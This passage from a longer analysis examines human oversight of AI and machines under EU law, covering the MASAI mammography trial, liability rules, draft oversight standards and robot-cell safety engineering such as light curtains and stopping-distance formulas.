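It is also unclear who should do the testing. Before the sale, the provider does not know the deployer's recruiters, their workload or their managers. The deployer does, but a small deployer may lack the expertise or enough cases to run a test. The provider could reasonably test the tool with typical recruiters and state in the instructions for use how often they catch its errors and how often they wrongly override it. The deployer could then check whether its own recruiters do about as well.

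### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is an example of using measured results to decide how many people need to check a case. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

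The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93.

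Headlines reported a 12% reduction, but a gap of about 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it was not. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was significantly higher than the 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who get a correct all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds, from earlier analyses of the trial, that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening detected 29% more cancers. In terms of the formula above, the new arrangement caught more errors without adding false alarms.

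A health service can use these results without first establishing how well each radiologist understands the software. They support having one radiologist read most mammograms, but not removing radiologists altogether, because the trial had no group in which the software worked alone and so did not measure how much the remaining radiologist contributes. MASAI tested a division of labour between software and doctors, of which oversight is only one part.

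Few employers could copy it. A national screening programme has over 100,000 cases to offer, and a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually.

### Leaving results to liability law

Courts also look at results, because a claim for damages starts with harm. Hacker and colleagues would rely more heavily on such claims. Their study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop. It proposes removing deployers' duties under Article 26(5) to monitor high-risk systems and suspend their use, to the extent that tort law (civil liability for harm) already imposes those duties. Deployers would still have to inform providers and authorities about risks and incidents.

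Under tort law, anyone who uses a potentially harmful product must take reasonable precautions, which include monitoring it and, if the danger is serious enough, switching it off. This duty applies to every AI system, whether or not it counts as high-risk under the Act, and judges have decades of experience applying it. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory suggestions by its autocomplete function. The study also reports that companies are worried about Article 26. A representative of an industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications spoke of "an insane administrative effort".

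The proposal includes no test of how well overseers perform. The study comes closer to judging by results in its discussion of bias, where it would let developers choose their own methods as long as they show that bias has fallen. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for oversight.

Liability law would probably do more for the robot operator than for the job applicant. An injured operator knows about the injury and has good reason to claim, whereas a rejected applicant rarely learns that the tool misjudged them, let alone that a recruiter should have noticed. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that tort law has no public enforcement apparatus. This is a serious drawback for judging oversight by its results, because an authority that has to wait for a lawsuit cannot ask a deployer how many errors its overseers have missed.

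### The draft European standard

A technical standard may eventually settle how much testing the AI Act requires. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers. The human rights organisation WITNESS argues in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that the standard then determines what the law means in practice.

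The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, says it is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft but publishes the contents list of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for free. The risk management headings include "reaction timeframe" and the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention. The list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Under human factors, separate headings cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it.

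Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias, so a requirement to test for it would make measuring results part of the provider's work. A heading alone doesn't specify who must test whom or what counts as a pass. The heading on infeasibility suggests that the drafters expect some systems to act too fast for anyone to correct them.

The public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The European standards bodies can publish such a standard without a further formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, under an October 2025 decision described in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). WITNESS reported in October that the remaining AI Act standards were due by early 2027. The first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal covers quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*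 (2 December 2026). Following the oversight draft therefore does not yet give a provider a presumption of compliance.

### Harms that are hard to count

Serious harms are often too rare to measure directly. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 decisions, one would have to watch about 300,000 decisions without seeing it. Even for more common errors, it takes many decisions to measure precisely how often an overseer catches them. A system that is wrong 2% of the time makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. If an overseer catches 12 of them, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

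Airport security software tests screeners by inserting images of weapons or explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags. It records whether the screener reacts, then reveals that the item was a test. An employer could similarly add files with deliberately wrong scores to a recruiter's queue. If the recruiter caught 60% of 200 such files, the margin of error would be only about 7 percentage points. Because the employer would already know the right scores, nobody would have to argue afterwards about whether the recruiter should have caught an error.

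Planted cases must be realistic and fairly rare. If every fifth file is a fake, the recruiter will be more alert than on a normal day and the test will overstate the catch rate. Planted errors also don't measure how often the recruiter wrongly overrides the system. The employer can estimate that only from ordinary decisions that a second reviewer has confirmed.

Another limitation is that testers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. If nobody has discovered that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, the test will not include that error, and a recruiter who misses every real case may still score very well. A good test therefore requires someone to know the system's error pattern, though that person can be the tester rather than the overseer.

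Sometimes there is no right answer to plant in a test. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so overseers may succeed by one definition and fail by another. A panel of experienced recruiters could judge the same files independently, and the employer could count departures from the panel's shared verdict as errors. But the panel may share a prejudice, and the test would then reward overseers for sharing it. Measuring results still helps in such cases, but only after somebody has chosen and defended a definition of harm.

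Other harms come to light too late. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed, and a software company may release several new versions in that time. Green's proposal to run experiments before adoption avoids some of this delay, since wrong decisions in a laboratory don't harm anyone. But overseers in a laboratory know that researchers are watching, and they have no production targets to meet. Introducing the system gradually, starting with decisions that the deployer can still reverse, would reveal some problems that laboratory experiments miss.

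For the robot arm, a test can be quick and fairly conclusive. The employer can put a dummy in the arm's path and time the operator's reaction. If the operator needs a second and a half to press the stop button and the arm reaches the dummy in half a second, the operator cannot prevent that accident, however well they understand the robot.

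## The view that safety belongs in the machine

Training cannot help an operator whose reactions are slower than the robot arm. Safety engineers conclude that protection should not depend on those reactions. They try to build a machine that cannot hurt anyone, or that stops by itself when someone comes too close, and rely on human attention only for the remaining risk. This approach comes from machine building and is older than the debate about AI.

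### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100, the international standard on designing safe machinery, requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, or makes it less dangerous, by changing the machine itself. A designer can make the gap between two moving parts too narrow for a finger, limit the force of a drive, or move a greasing point to where nobody has to reach past the arm.
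2. Safeguarding protects people from the hazards that remain. It uses guards, which are physical barriers, and protective devices such as light curtains. Emergency stop buttons belong to this step as a complement.
3. Information for use covers the residual risk through warnings, signs, instructions and recommended training.

Designers may rely on safeguards only where a safer design is not practicable or does not reduce the risk enough. They may not use warnings as a substitute for a safer design or for safeguards.

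The current edition of EN ISO 12100 dates from 2010. Two drafts of its successor failed to win approval, and a third came out on 1 August 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*. The third draft keeps the 2010 diagram of the three steps, but France's labour ministry has objected to a new diagram beside it. The ministry thinks designers could use the new diagram's notion of "tolerable risk" to avoid following the steps in the required order. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to apply the same principles "in the order given", as quoted by the compliance website Certifico.

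### Why human attention ranks last

The second of the rejected drafts, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), explains the order. Protection inherent in the machine will probably keep working, but guards can fail or people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) explained it in almost the same words, so this part of the standard has been stable for more than twenty years. Both texts rely on experience and cite no figures, so the order still has to be checked against injury data.

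Under the 2025 draft, designers should expect operators to lose concentration, choose the easiest way to do a task and feel pressure to keep the machine running. When designers estimate a risk, they must allow for the "relatively low reliability" of training, skill and workplace rules compared with proven technical measures. They must not rely on training or experience where they could practicably fit a safeguard.

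The three kinds of measure also differ in how much they depend on what people do. A gap too narrow for a hand protects everyone without any effort. A fence works as long as nobody takes it down. A warning sign works only if each person who passes reads it, remembers it and acts on it every time, including at the end of a night shift.

Supervision with a stop button depends on both the button and the person watching. ISO treats the button as a complement to other safeguards. The supervisor's attention is an organisational measure taken by the employer, and designers must regard such measures as relatively unreliable.

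### How a robot cell protects people

The arm that lifts parts out of a press would normally work in a robot cell, a safeguarded area containing the robot and its associated machinery. The main standard for such cells is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished application and the cell around it.

Suppose a worker wants to pick up a part that has fallen near the arm. A fence surrounds the cell, and nobody can remove its panels without tools, so the worker uses the gate. The gate has an interlock that stops the arm if someone opens the gate while the arm is moving. The arm cannot run again until somebody closes the gate. If the arm takes several seconds to stop, a lock can keep the gate shut until the danger is over.

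The cell also needs an opening for finished parts to leave. A light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, can protect this opening. When a hand or a body interrupts a beam, the arm stops. The control system can briefly suspend the curtain to let a part through, which engineers call muting.

A worker who has walked fully through the curtain no longer interrupts any beam. A laser scanner can sweep the floor inside the cell and keep the arm stopped while it detects someone there.

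In some cells, people and robots share a space while the robot is working. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, written for a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes three safety functions for this purpose:

- With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away the person is, and the robot slows down or stops before the distance becomes too small. The camera system that slows the arm in the factory example works this way.
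- With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but the contact has to stay below set limits. Part 2 has separate limits for brief contact, where the person can recoil, and for contact that traps part of the body.
- With hand-guided control, the robot moves under the direct guidance of a person's hand.

Limiting a robot's speed greatly reduces the energy it carries, because the energy of a moving mass grows with the square of its speed. Ten kilograms moving at 2 metres per second carry 20 joules. At 0.25 metres per second they carry about 0.3 joules, one sixty-fourth as much. According to KAN, the new Part 1 has much lower requirements for small robots that stay within 10 kilograms of moving mass, 50 newtons of force and 0.25 metres per second.

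A robot that moves gently can still do a dangerous job. BSI's text contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, and the bolt can burn someone however gently the arm presents it. Part 2 therefore no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can be tested for safety in shared work.

The revision relies more on built-in protection than the 2011 edition did. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Earlier editions allowed some protective devices to be switched off at high speed in manual mode, relying on a person to watch the robot. KAN, describing the final drafts, reports that this is no longer permitted.

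### How reliable a safeguard has to be

A light curtain can stop the arm only if the sensors, wiring and switches connecting it to the brakes all work. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, rates each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not respond when needed. Such a failure leads to an injury only if someone enters the danger zone before it is repaired.

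There are five performance levels. The failure ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them into years of non-stop running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
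| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,100 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |

The 2023 edition of the standard calls the figure in the middle column an average frequency, where older texts call it a probability. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes this as purely a change of wording.

The level a safety function needs depends on the danger, which designers assess with three questions set out by the insurers' research institute, IFA (2017). Would the injury be permanent, such as the loss of a limb? Is someone in the danger zone often, for instance more than once every fifteen minutes, or for long periods? Could that person still avoid the accident, perhaps because the machine moves slowly? If all three have the worst answer, the function needs level e. Designers therefore take some account of human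 reactions, but only in deciding how reliable the safeguard must be.

Engineers reach the higher levels with better components, duplication and automatic testing. The gate of the robot cell might have two switches instead of one, with a controller that compares their signals. If one switch sticks, the other still stops the arm. The controller detects the mismatch and keeps the arm off until someone has repaired the fault. The two switches should not share a weakness, because the same dirt or heat could then disable both.

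These ratings can be roughly compared with a human supervisor's reliability. Suppose the cell runs 4,000 hours a year and someone enters the danger zone once an hour. A light curtain at the weak end of level d would fail dangerously about once in 250 years. A supervisor who missed only one entry in a thousand would miss four a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the light curtain's advantage, because a failed curtain protects nobody until someone discovers the fault, whereas a supervisor who misses one person may well see the next. This is why automatic testing counts for so much in the rating. A manufacturer with 1,000 such cells in use should still expect up to four dangerous failures a year.

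The failure rate covers random hardware faults but not design mistakes, such as a software error or a wrongly specified safety function. The standard deals with these through rules on development, review and testing, but a level d rating doesn't show how well a company has followed them. Even for hardware, the calculated rate depends partly on the method of calculation, as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on one such method, acknowledges, so it makes sense to treat the figures as orders of magnitude.

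They also assume that engineers can predict how a device will fail. Esben Østergaard, the founder of the robot maker Universal Robots, argues in Robotics 24/7's *Robotics Leaders Ask Policymakers to Reconsider EU AI Act* that this isn't possible with neural networks. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition's section on software has no specific requirements for AI.

### What one second costs

A safeguard also has to act early enough. If the light curtain is too close to the arm, a person can walk through it and reach the arm before it has stopped. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance. Its current edition dates from 2024 and uses this formula, as explained in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

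*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*

*S* is the distance between the safeguard and the danger point. *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, set at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. *T* is the total time until the machine has stopped, which is the sum of the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. *DDS* adds the distance someone can reach past the protective device, and *Z* allows for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

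If an arm has a total stopping time *T* of 0.3 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres before it stops, so the light curtain must be at least that far away, plus the supplements. If a supervisor replaces the curtain and needs one more second to notice the person and press stop, *T* rises to 1.3 seconds and the person covers 2.08 metres. Someone who started one metre from the arm would reach it after about 0.6 seconds, before the supervisor had pressed the button.

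The arm may also be moving towards the person. The 2024 edition added a term for this, which matters for speed and separation monitoring. Suppose the arm approaches at 1 metre per second, the safety devices take 0.1 seconds to respond, and braking takes the remaining 0.2 seconds. The arm travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.1 metres while braking.

| | Automatic stop | Supervisor presses stop |
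|---|---|---|
| Time until the arm stands still | 0.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Distance the person walks | 0.48 m | 2.08 m |
| Distance the arm moves towards the person | 0.20 m | 1.20 m |
| Separation needed, before supplements | 0.68 m | 3.28 m |

Marking a line on the floor 3.28 metres away would not make human supervision reliable, because the formula works only when *T* has a dependable upper limit. Pilz explains that engineers set this limit by measuring *T* ten times and using the highest value, but a person's reaction time has no such limit. A supervisor who usually reacts within a second may be answering a colleague's question when somebody crosses the line, and then no distance on the factory floor would be enough.

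The standard's assumptions can fail too. The previous edition (ISO, 2010) did not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, two and a half times the distance allowed for walking.

### The work that remains for people

The draft of ISO 12100 requires designers to identify hazards in tasks that include setting, testing, programming, clearing jams, finding faults, cleaning, maintenance and restarting after an unplanned stop. Many of these tasks take place inside the guards, and some require people to suspend a safeguard. Automation can make this work more dangerous even as it makes normal operation safer. For example, the draft warns that automatic feeding devices help prevent accidents to operators but can create hazards when someone has to correct a fault.

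Setting up a robot is the clearest case, since teaching the arm a movement may require a technician to stand next to it, where the fence offers no protection. The technician holds a portable control with a three-position enabling button. The arm can move only while the technician keeps the button in the middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might. This protection is built in, but it depends on a skilled person who knows where the arm will go next.

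People also have to inspect the safeguards. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a walking person gets 16 centimetres further before the arm stops, and a light curtain that was in the right place may now be too close. An inspector should also look for signs of tampering, such as a gate switch held down with tape, which leaves workers unprotected. Workers have a reason to bypass a safeguard that slows production or gets in the way of a task. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise this temptation. One way is to let workers clear common jams from outside the fence.

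Restarting calls for human judgement because one worker may still be inside the cell, kneeling behind the press, when another closes the gate. Under the draft of ISO 12100, the arm must generally stay stopped after a person has left the detection zone, until an operator deliberately starts it again. The control must be out of reach of anyone inside, and the operator must be able to see the danger zone from it. The reset also has to respond to a change in the signal, so a jammed button should not count as a reset. The draft allows an exception, under strict conditions, for some machines with short cycles, which may start again when the worker's hand leaves the light curtain. Someone who restarts a cell from another building may not see the person behind the press. DGUV notes that designers must by default restrict remote access so that it cannot endanger anyone.

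Safety functions also do not respond to events that nobody foresaw, because designers have to specify in advance which events trigger them and how the machine should react. According to BSI's text, no standard can list every significant hazard of a robot application, because applications vary too much. If a worn gripper lets go of a part in mid-swing, the light curtain will not stop the part from flying out of the cell. ISO (2024) excludes ejected materials and mechanical failures from the separation distances in ISO 13855. A solid fence panel might catch the part, but only if somebody foresaw this and made the panel strong enough.

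Finding such hazards depends largely on investigation. If the light curtain stops the arm five times in one shift, each stop has protected someone, but a person still needs to find out why people keep walking through it. The reason may be that the shortest way to the toilets leads past the cell. The draft of ISO 12100 tells designers to use records of accidents, malfunctions and near misses, and warns them not to assume that a lack of accidents means the risk is low.

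### Replacing the watcher, keeping the responsibility

A company can stop paying someone to watch the arm all day and still need people for the other tasks described above. Watching requires a person to notice a rare event and react within a fraction of a second, whereas an inspector or investigator has time to take measurements, consult the manual and ask a colleague. An operator who is unsure whether the cell is empty can walk over and look while the arm stays in its safe state.

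The cell also still has an emergency stop. Anyone who sees a danger that the designers missed can press it, and sometimes this will prevent an injury. But protecting people from the hazards that the designers knew about should not depend on it.

The Machinery Regulation similarly divides the work between machine and supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse vehicle. In the EUR-Lex version from before the July 2026 amendment, the vehicle's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. The supervisor receives alerts and can stop the vehicle, start it or move it to a safe position, but does not have to watch it constantly. The vehicle may not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

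Building safety into a machine moves much of the responsibility to people who make their decisions before the shift begins. Their mistakes last longer than a supervisor's and endanger everyone who works at the machine, not just whoever is near it at the moment of a lapse. An integrator, the company that assembles the cell, might measure the arm's stopping time with an empty gripper and get 0.3 seconds, although the arm needs 0.5 seconds with a heavy part. The light curtain would then be 32 centimetres too close on every shift until someone measured again.

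The people who remain therefore need to understand the safeguards, especially what each one detects and misses. A technician who thinks a light curtain detects anyone inside the cell may restart the arm while a colleague stands behind the beams. The operator at the control panel may need to know less about how the arm chooses its path, since the fence works whichever path it takes.

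## What European law lets a built-in safeguard replace

A fence can protect people whichever path a robot arm takes. Whether the law still requires a human overseer alongside such a safeguard depends on the type of product. The AI Act's oversight duty no longer covers machinery directly, but from August 2028 it will cover AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices.

The guide by Spain's AI agency, AESIA, gives the example of a smart insulin pump. Suppose an AI system sets the pump's doses, and the provider has built in two limits. The pump never delivers more than a fixed amount per hour, whatever the AI system calculates, and it stops when the patient's blood sugar falls below a certain level. Neither limit depends on a person's decision. Do these limits satisfy Article 14 on their own, or must a doctor still be able to oversee the pump?

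### Two readings of Article 14

A provider who thinks the limits are enough would start with paragraph 3. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must ensure oversight "through either one or both" of built-in measures and measures for the deployer, so it may rely on built-in measures alone. The provider could also cite proportionality and the emphasis on residual risk in paragraph 2, because a doctor has little left to oversee if the limits prevent nearly every dangerous dose. Recital 73, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also supports this reading. Under it, oversight measures should include "in-built operational constraints", which fairly describes the pump's limits.

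The opposite reading starts with paragraph 1, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. On this reading, a built-in oversight measure is something that helps a person oversee, such as a display, an alarm or a stop button. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to understand and do. It begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so the list also binds a provider that has chosen only built-in measures. The sentence in Recital 73 that mentions operational constraints also requires that the system respond to its human operator and that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

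The text supports this second reading better. If a safeguard could satisfy Article 14 by itself, the reference to paragraph 3 at the start of paragraph 4 would make little sense. The lawmakers also wrote exceptions where they wanted them. Paragraph 5 exempts some police and border uses from the two-person check on biometric matches, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2), which requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people, exempts systems with good safeguards. The phrase "either one or both" concerns who puts the measures in place. A provider that builds in all the measures need not ask the hospital for extra checks, but a doctor must still be able to use those measures.

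Non-binding official guidance supports this reading. The Commission's summary of Article 14 lists "built-in safeguards" among the oversight measures and adds that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system. AESIA reads paragraph 3 as a duty to supply measures that make human monitoring easier. It also holds that a person must be present at some point in the process and that people may never hand over control completely, partly because someone must remain accountable. No court has had to decide the question, because Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

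### How small the overseer's task can become

The safeguard reading is right that a good safeguard reduces what the overseer has to do, because paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate". With the two limits in place, the doctor could reasonably review the doses at check-ups and after alerts, whereas without them someone might have to be ready to stop the pump at any hour of the night.

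The doctor would still need to know which errors the pump's limits miss. A dose below the hourly maximum can still be too high for a child or too low for a patient with an infection. Because the limits were not designed to catch such errors, knowing about them becomes the main part of the doctor's job.

Article 14 does not seem to let the overseer's task shrink to nothing, because the words "appropriate and proportionate" qualify the list in paragraph 4 but not paragraph 1. The best candidate for an exception would be a system that acts within milliseconds, where any human intervention would come too late or make things worse. Even there, somebody can decide whether to use the system at all, read its logs afterwards and take it out of service, and this seems to be the minimum that Article 14 requires. AESIA adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise, the more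 demanding the testing and governance must be.

### Why a person cannot replace a safeguard either

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, which governs risk management, requires the provider to ensure three things:

- It eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
- Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
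- It gives deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

This order closely resembles the one in ISO 12100. Article 9 does not expressly require providers to follow it, but the wording largely implies it, since control measures address only the risks that design cannot eliminate. The list does not name human oversight. An alarm or a stop button would fit under control measures, and teaching the doctor about the pump's errors would fit under information and training, both of which come after design.

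Article 9 therefore prevents a provider from leaving out a feasible dose limit because a doctor will be watching. Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act, similarly warns that a human in the loop should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards (Leiden University, 2026). Article 14, in turn, prevents the provider from using a safeguard to replace human oversight.

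Article 9(4) requires a provider to consider how the requirements for high-risk systems interact and to strike "an appropriate balance" in the measures it uses to fulfil them. This helps a provider that wants to give the overseer a smaller role because it has invested in design. But the balance applies only to those measures, so the provider must still meet every requirement. Under Article 9(6), testing must also ensure that the system complies with all the requirements, including Article 14.

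### The Machinery Regulation's own rules

Machinery law goes further towards letting safeguards replace a human supervisor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, still gave that date in August, after the July amendment. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the old directive before that date.

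Annex III to the regulation contains the health and safety requirements. Besides the order of measures familiar from ISO 12100, it has two rules that limit how far a manufacturer can rely on a supervisor:

- Emergency stop devices must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".
- To reduce fatigue and stress, designers must take into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

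These rules don't require a person to watch a properly guarded robot arm. In automatic mode, the arm may restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. On a stationary machine like this one, the built-in safeguard can lawfully replace a human watcher, though people still have to set up, inspect and repair the cell.

The regulation refers to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy, and avoids the term "artificial intelligence". Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it will do and why. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, considers the power to correct such machines similar to Article 14, although the two laws differ in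 detail.

Driverless vehicles in a warehouse come under additional rules, because they count as autonomous mobile machinery. They must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. A remote supervisor then has a narrower role than an overseer under the AI Act:

| | AI Act, Article 14 | Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machinery |
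|---|---|---|
| What the person must be able to know | The system's relevant capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output | How the machine is operating, moving and positioned, plus alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations |
| What the person can do | Disregard, override or reverse any output, and stop the system | Start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position |
| How closely the person must watch | Closely enough to monitor the system "duly" | Not permanently |
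| What happens if the supervisory function is off | No specific rule | The machine cannot operate |

The supervisor may use these powers only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or through a device, and while the protective devices are operational. Read literally, these conditions also apply to stopping, so a supervisor whose video link had failed would not be allowed to stop the machine remotely. The drafters were presumably thinking of starting and moving it.

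The regulation is less clear about when a vehicle needs a supervisor at all. It requires a supervisory function "where relevant". Mahler writes that such a function must exist, but that the regulation does not specify when supervision is necessary or how a company should staff it. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European agricultural machinery industry's association, calls the function a "possibility". The most plausible interpretation is that the manufacturer uses its risk assessment to decide whether a vehicle needs a supervisory function, and that a vehicle with one may run only while that function is active.

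### What changed in July 2026

Until July 2026, an AI safety component in a machine was due to come under both the AI Act and machinery law. For products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. Read literally, the change also removes the AI literacy duty for these systems.

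The move affects only AI that is high-risk because of its safety role in a machine. If the camera system that slows the robot's arm also rated the operator's work, the rating could count as a high-risk use in employment, and Article 14 would then apply to it directly.

To replace the lost requirements, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. These acts will add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the "relevant" requirements from the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14, as well as those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months,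 and either can extend that period by another two months.

In the meantime, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards. If a high-risk AI system in a machine follows them, the law presumes that it meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. This helps little with oversight for now, because the standard on human oversight is still a draft.

Under the amendment's new definition of a safety component, whether AI has a safety function depends on the provider's intended purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

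Disputes will probably concern systems sold as assistance. Suppose a provider markets a pedestrian detector for forklifts as a convenience for the driver. If the detector misses someone, the provider may argue that the driver should have been looking anyway, so the failure created no new danger. A driver who has come to rely on the detector would disagree, and the amendment does not settle who is right.

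The other condition for high-risk status, a third-party conformity assessment, is also open to dispute. The Machinery Regulation provides for such an assessment where safety components have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but as Mahler notes, it does not define how that behaviour evolves. A manufacturer could argue that a detector does not evolve if it stops learning before it leaves the factory. If that argument succeeded, the new requirements might not apply to some of the AI systems that workers most depend on.

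### A separate power for other products

The insulin pump remains in Section A, but the amendment could still affect it. The new Article 2(13) also lets the Commission limit certain duties where a product law already protects people equally well or better, and the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will do so. It can limit Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight, and Articles 17 to 25, but it must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

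This is the closest the AI Act comes to letting a safeguard replace an overseer. The test compares levels of protection, so the product law does not necessarily need its own rule on human oversight. If medical device law required dose limits that protected patients at least as well as a doctor's supervision, the Commission could arguably limit Article 14 for such pumps. A provider could not make that decision itself, however good its pump was.

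Article 26 is not on the list, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the pump, even though the pump's provider might no longer have to enable them to do so. The Commission would have to avoid this mismatch when it sets the conditions for any limitation.

### Double regulation or a gap in protection

Parts of the machinery industry lobbied for the move to Section B, arguing that simpler compliance would make European companies more competitive. Their complaint about double regulation had some basis, since Mahler found that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act overlapped on human oversight and record-keeping, and used slightly different terms for similar things. For the same safety component, the Machinery Regulation would have required a manufacturer to enable a record of safety-related decisions, kept for one year, and the AI Act would have required event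 logs, kept for at least six months. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will now not have to assess an AI component separately under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law.

But the AI Act already had ways to reduce the duplication, as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) points out in an article for Social Europe, an online magazine. The Act placed the assessment of AI components within the machinery procedure and let manufacturers combine their risk and quality management under both laws. ETUC concludes that the move created an avoidable risk for workers.

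The ETUC's article describes a forklift with an AI system that is meant to brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, the driver and safety representatives have no record to show what went wrong. The confederation fears that machinery law will have no equivalent AI rules until August 2028, and that later rules may be weaker. It also objects to relying on standards in the meantime, because a standard can set out how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

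The confederation's claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations is too strong. From January 2027, the regulation will restrict what self-evolving machines may do and require that they can record data on their safety-related decisions. The confederation is right that this falls short of the AI Act, which has detailed rules on training data and bias, for example. Another weakness is that the driver and the safety representative in the forklift story might never see the recorded data, because the regulation provides for it only so that a manufacturer can prove compliance to a national authority on request.

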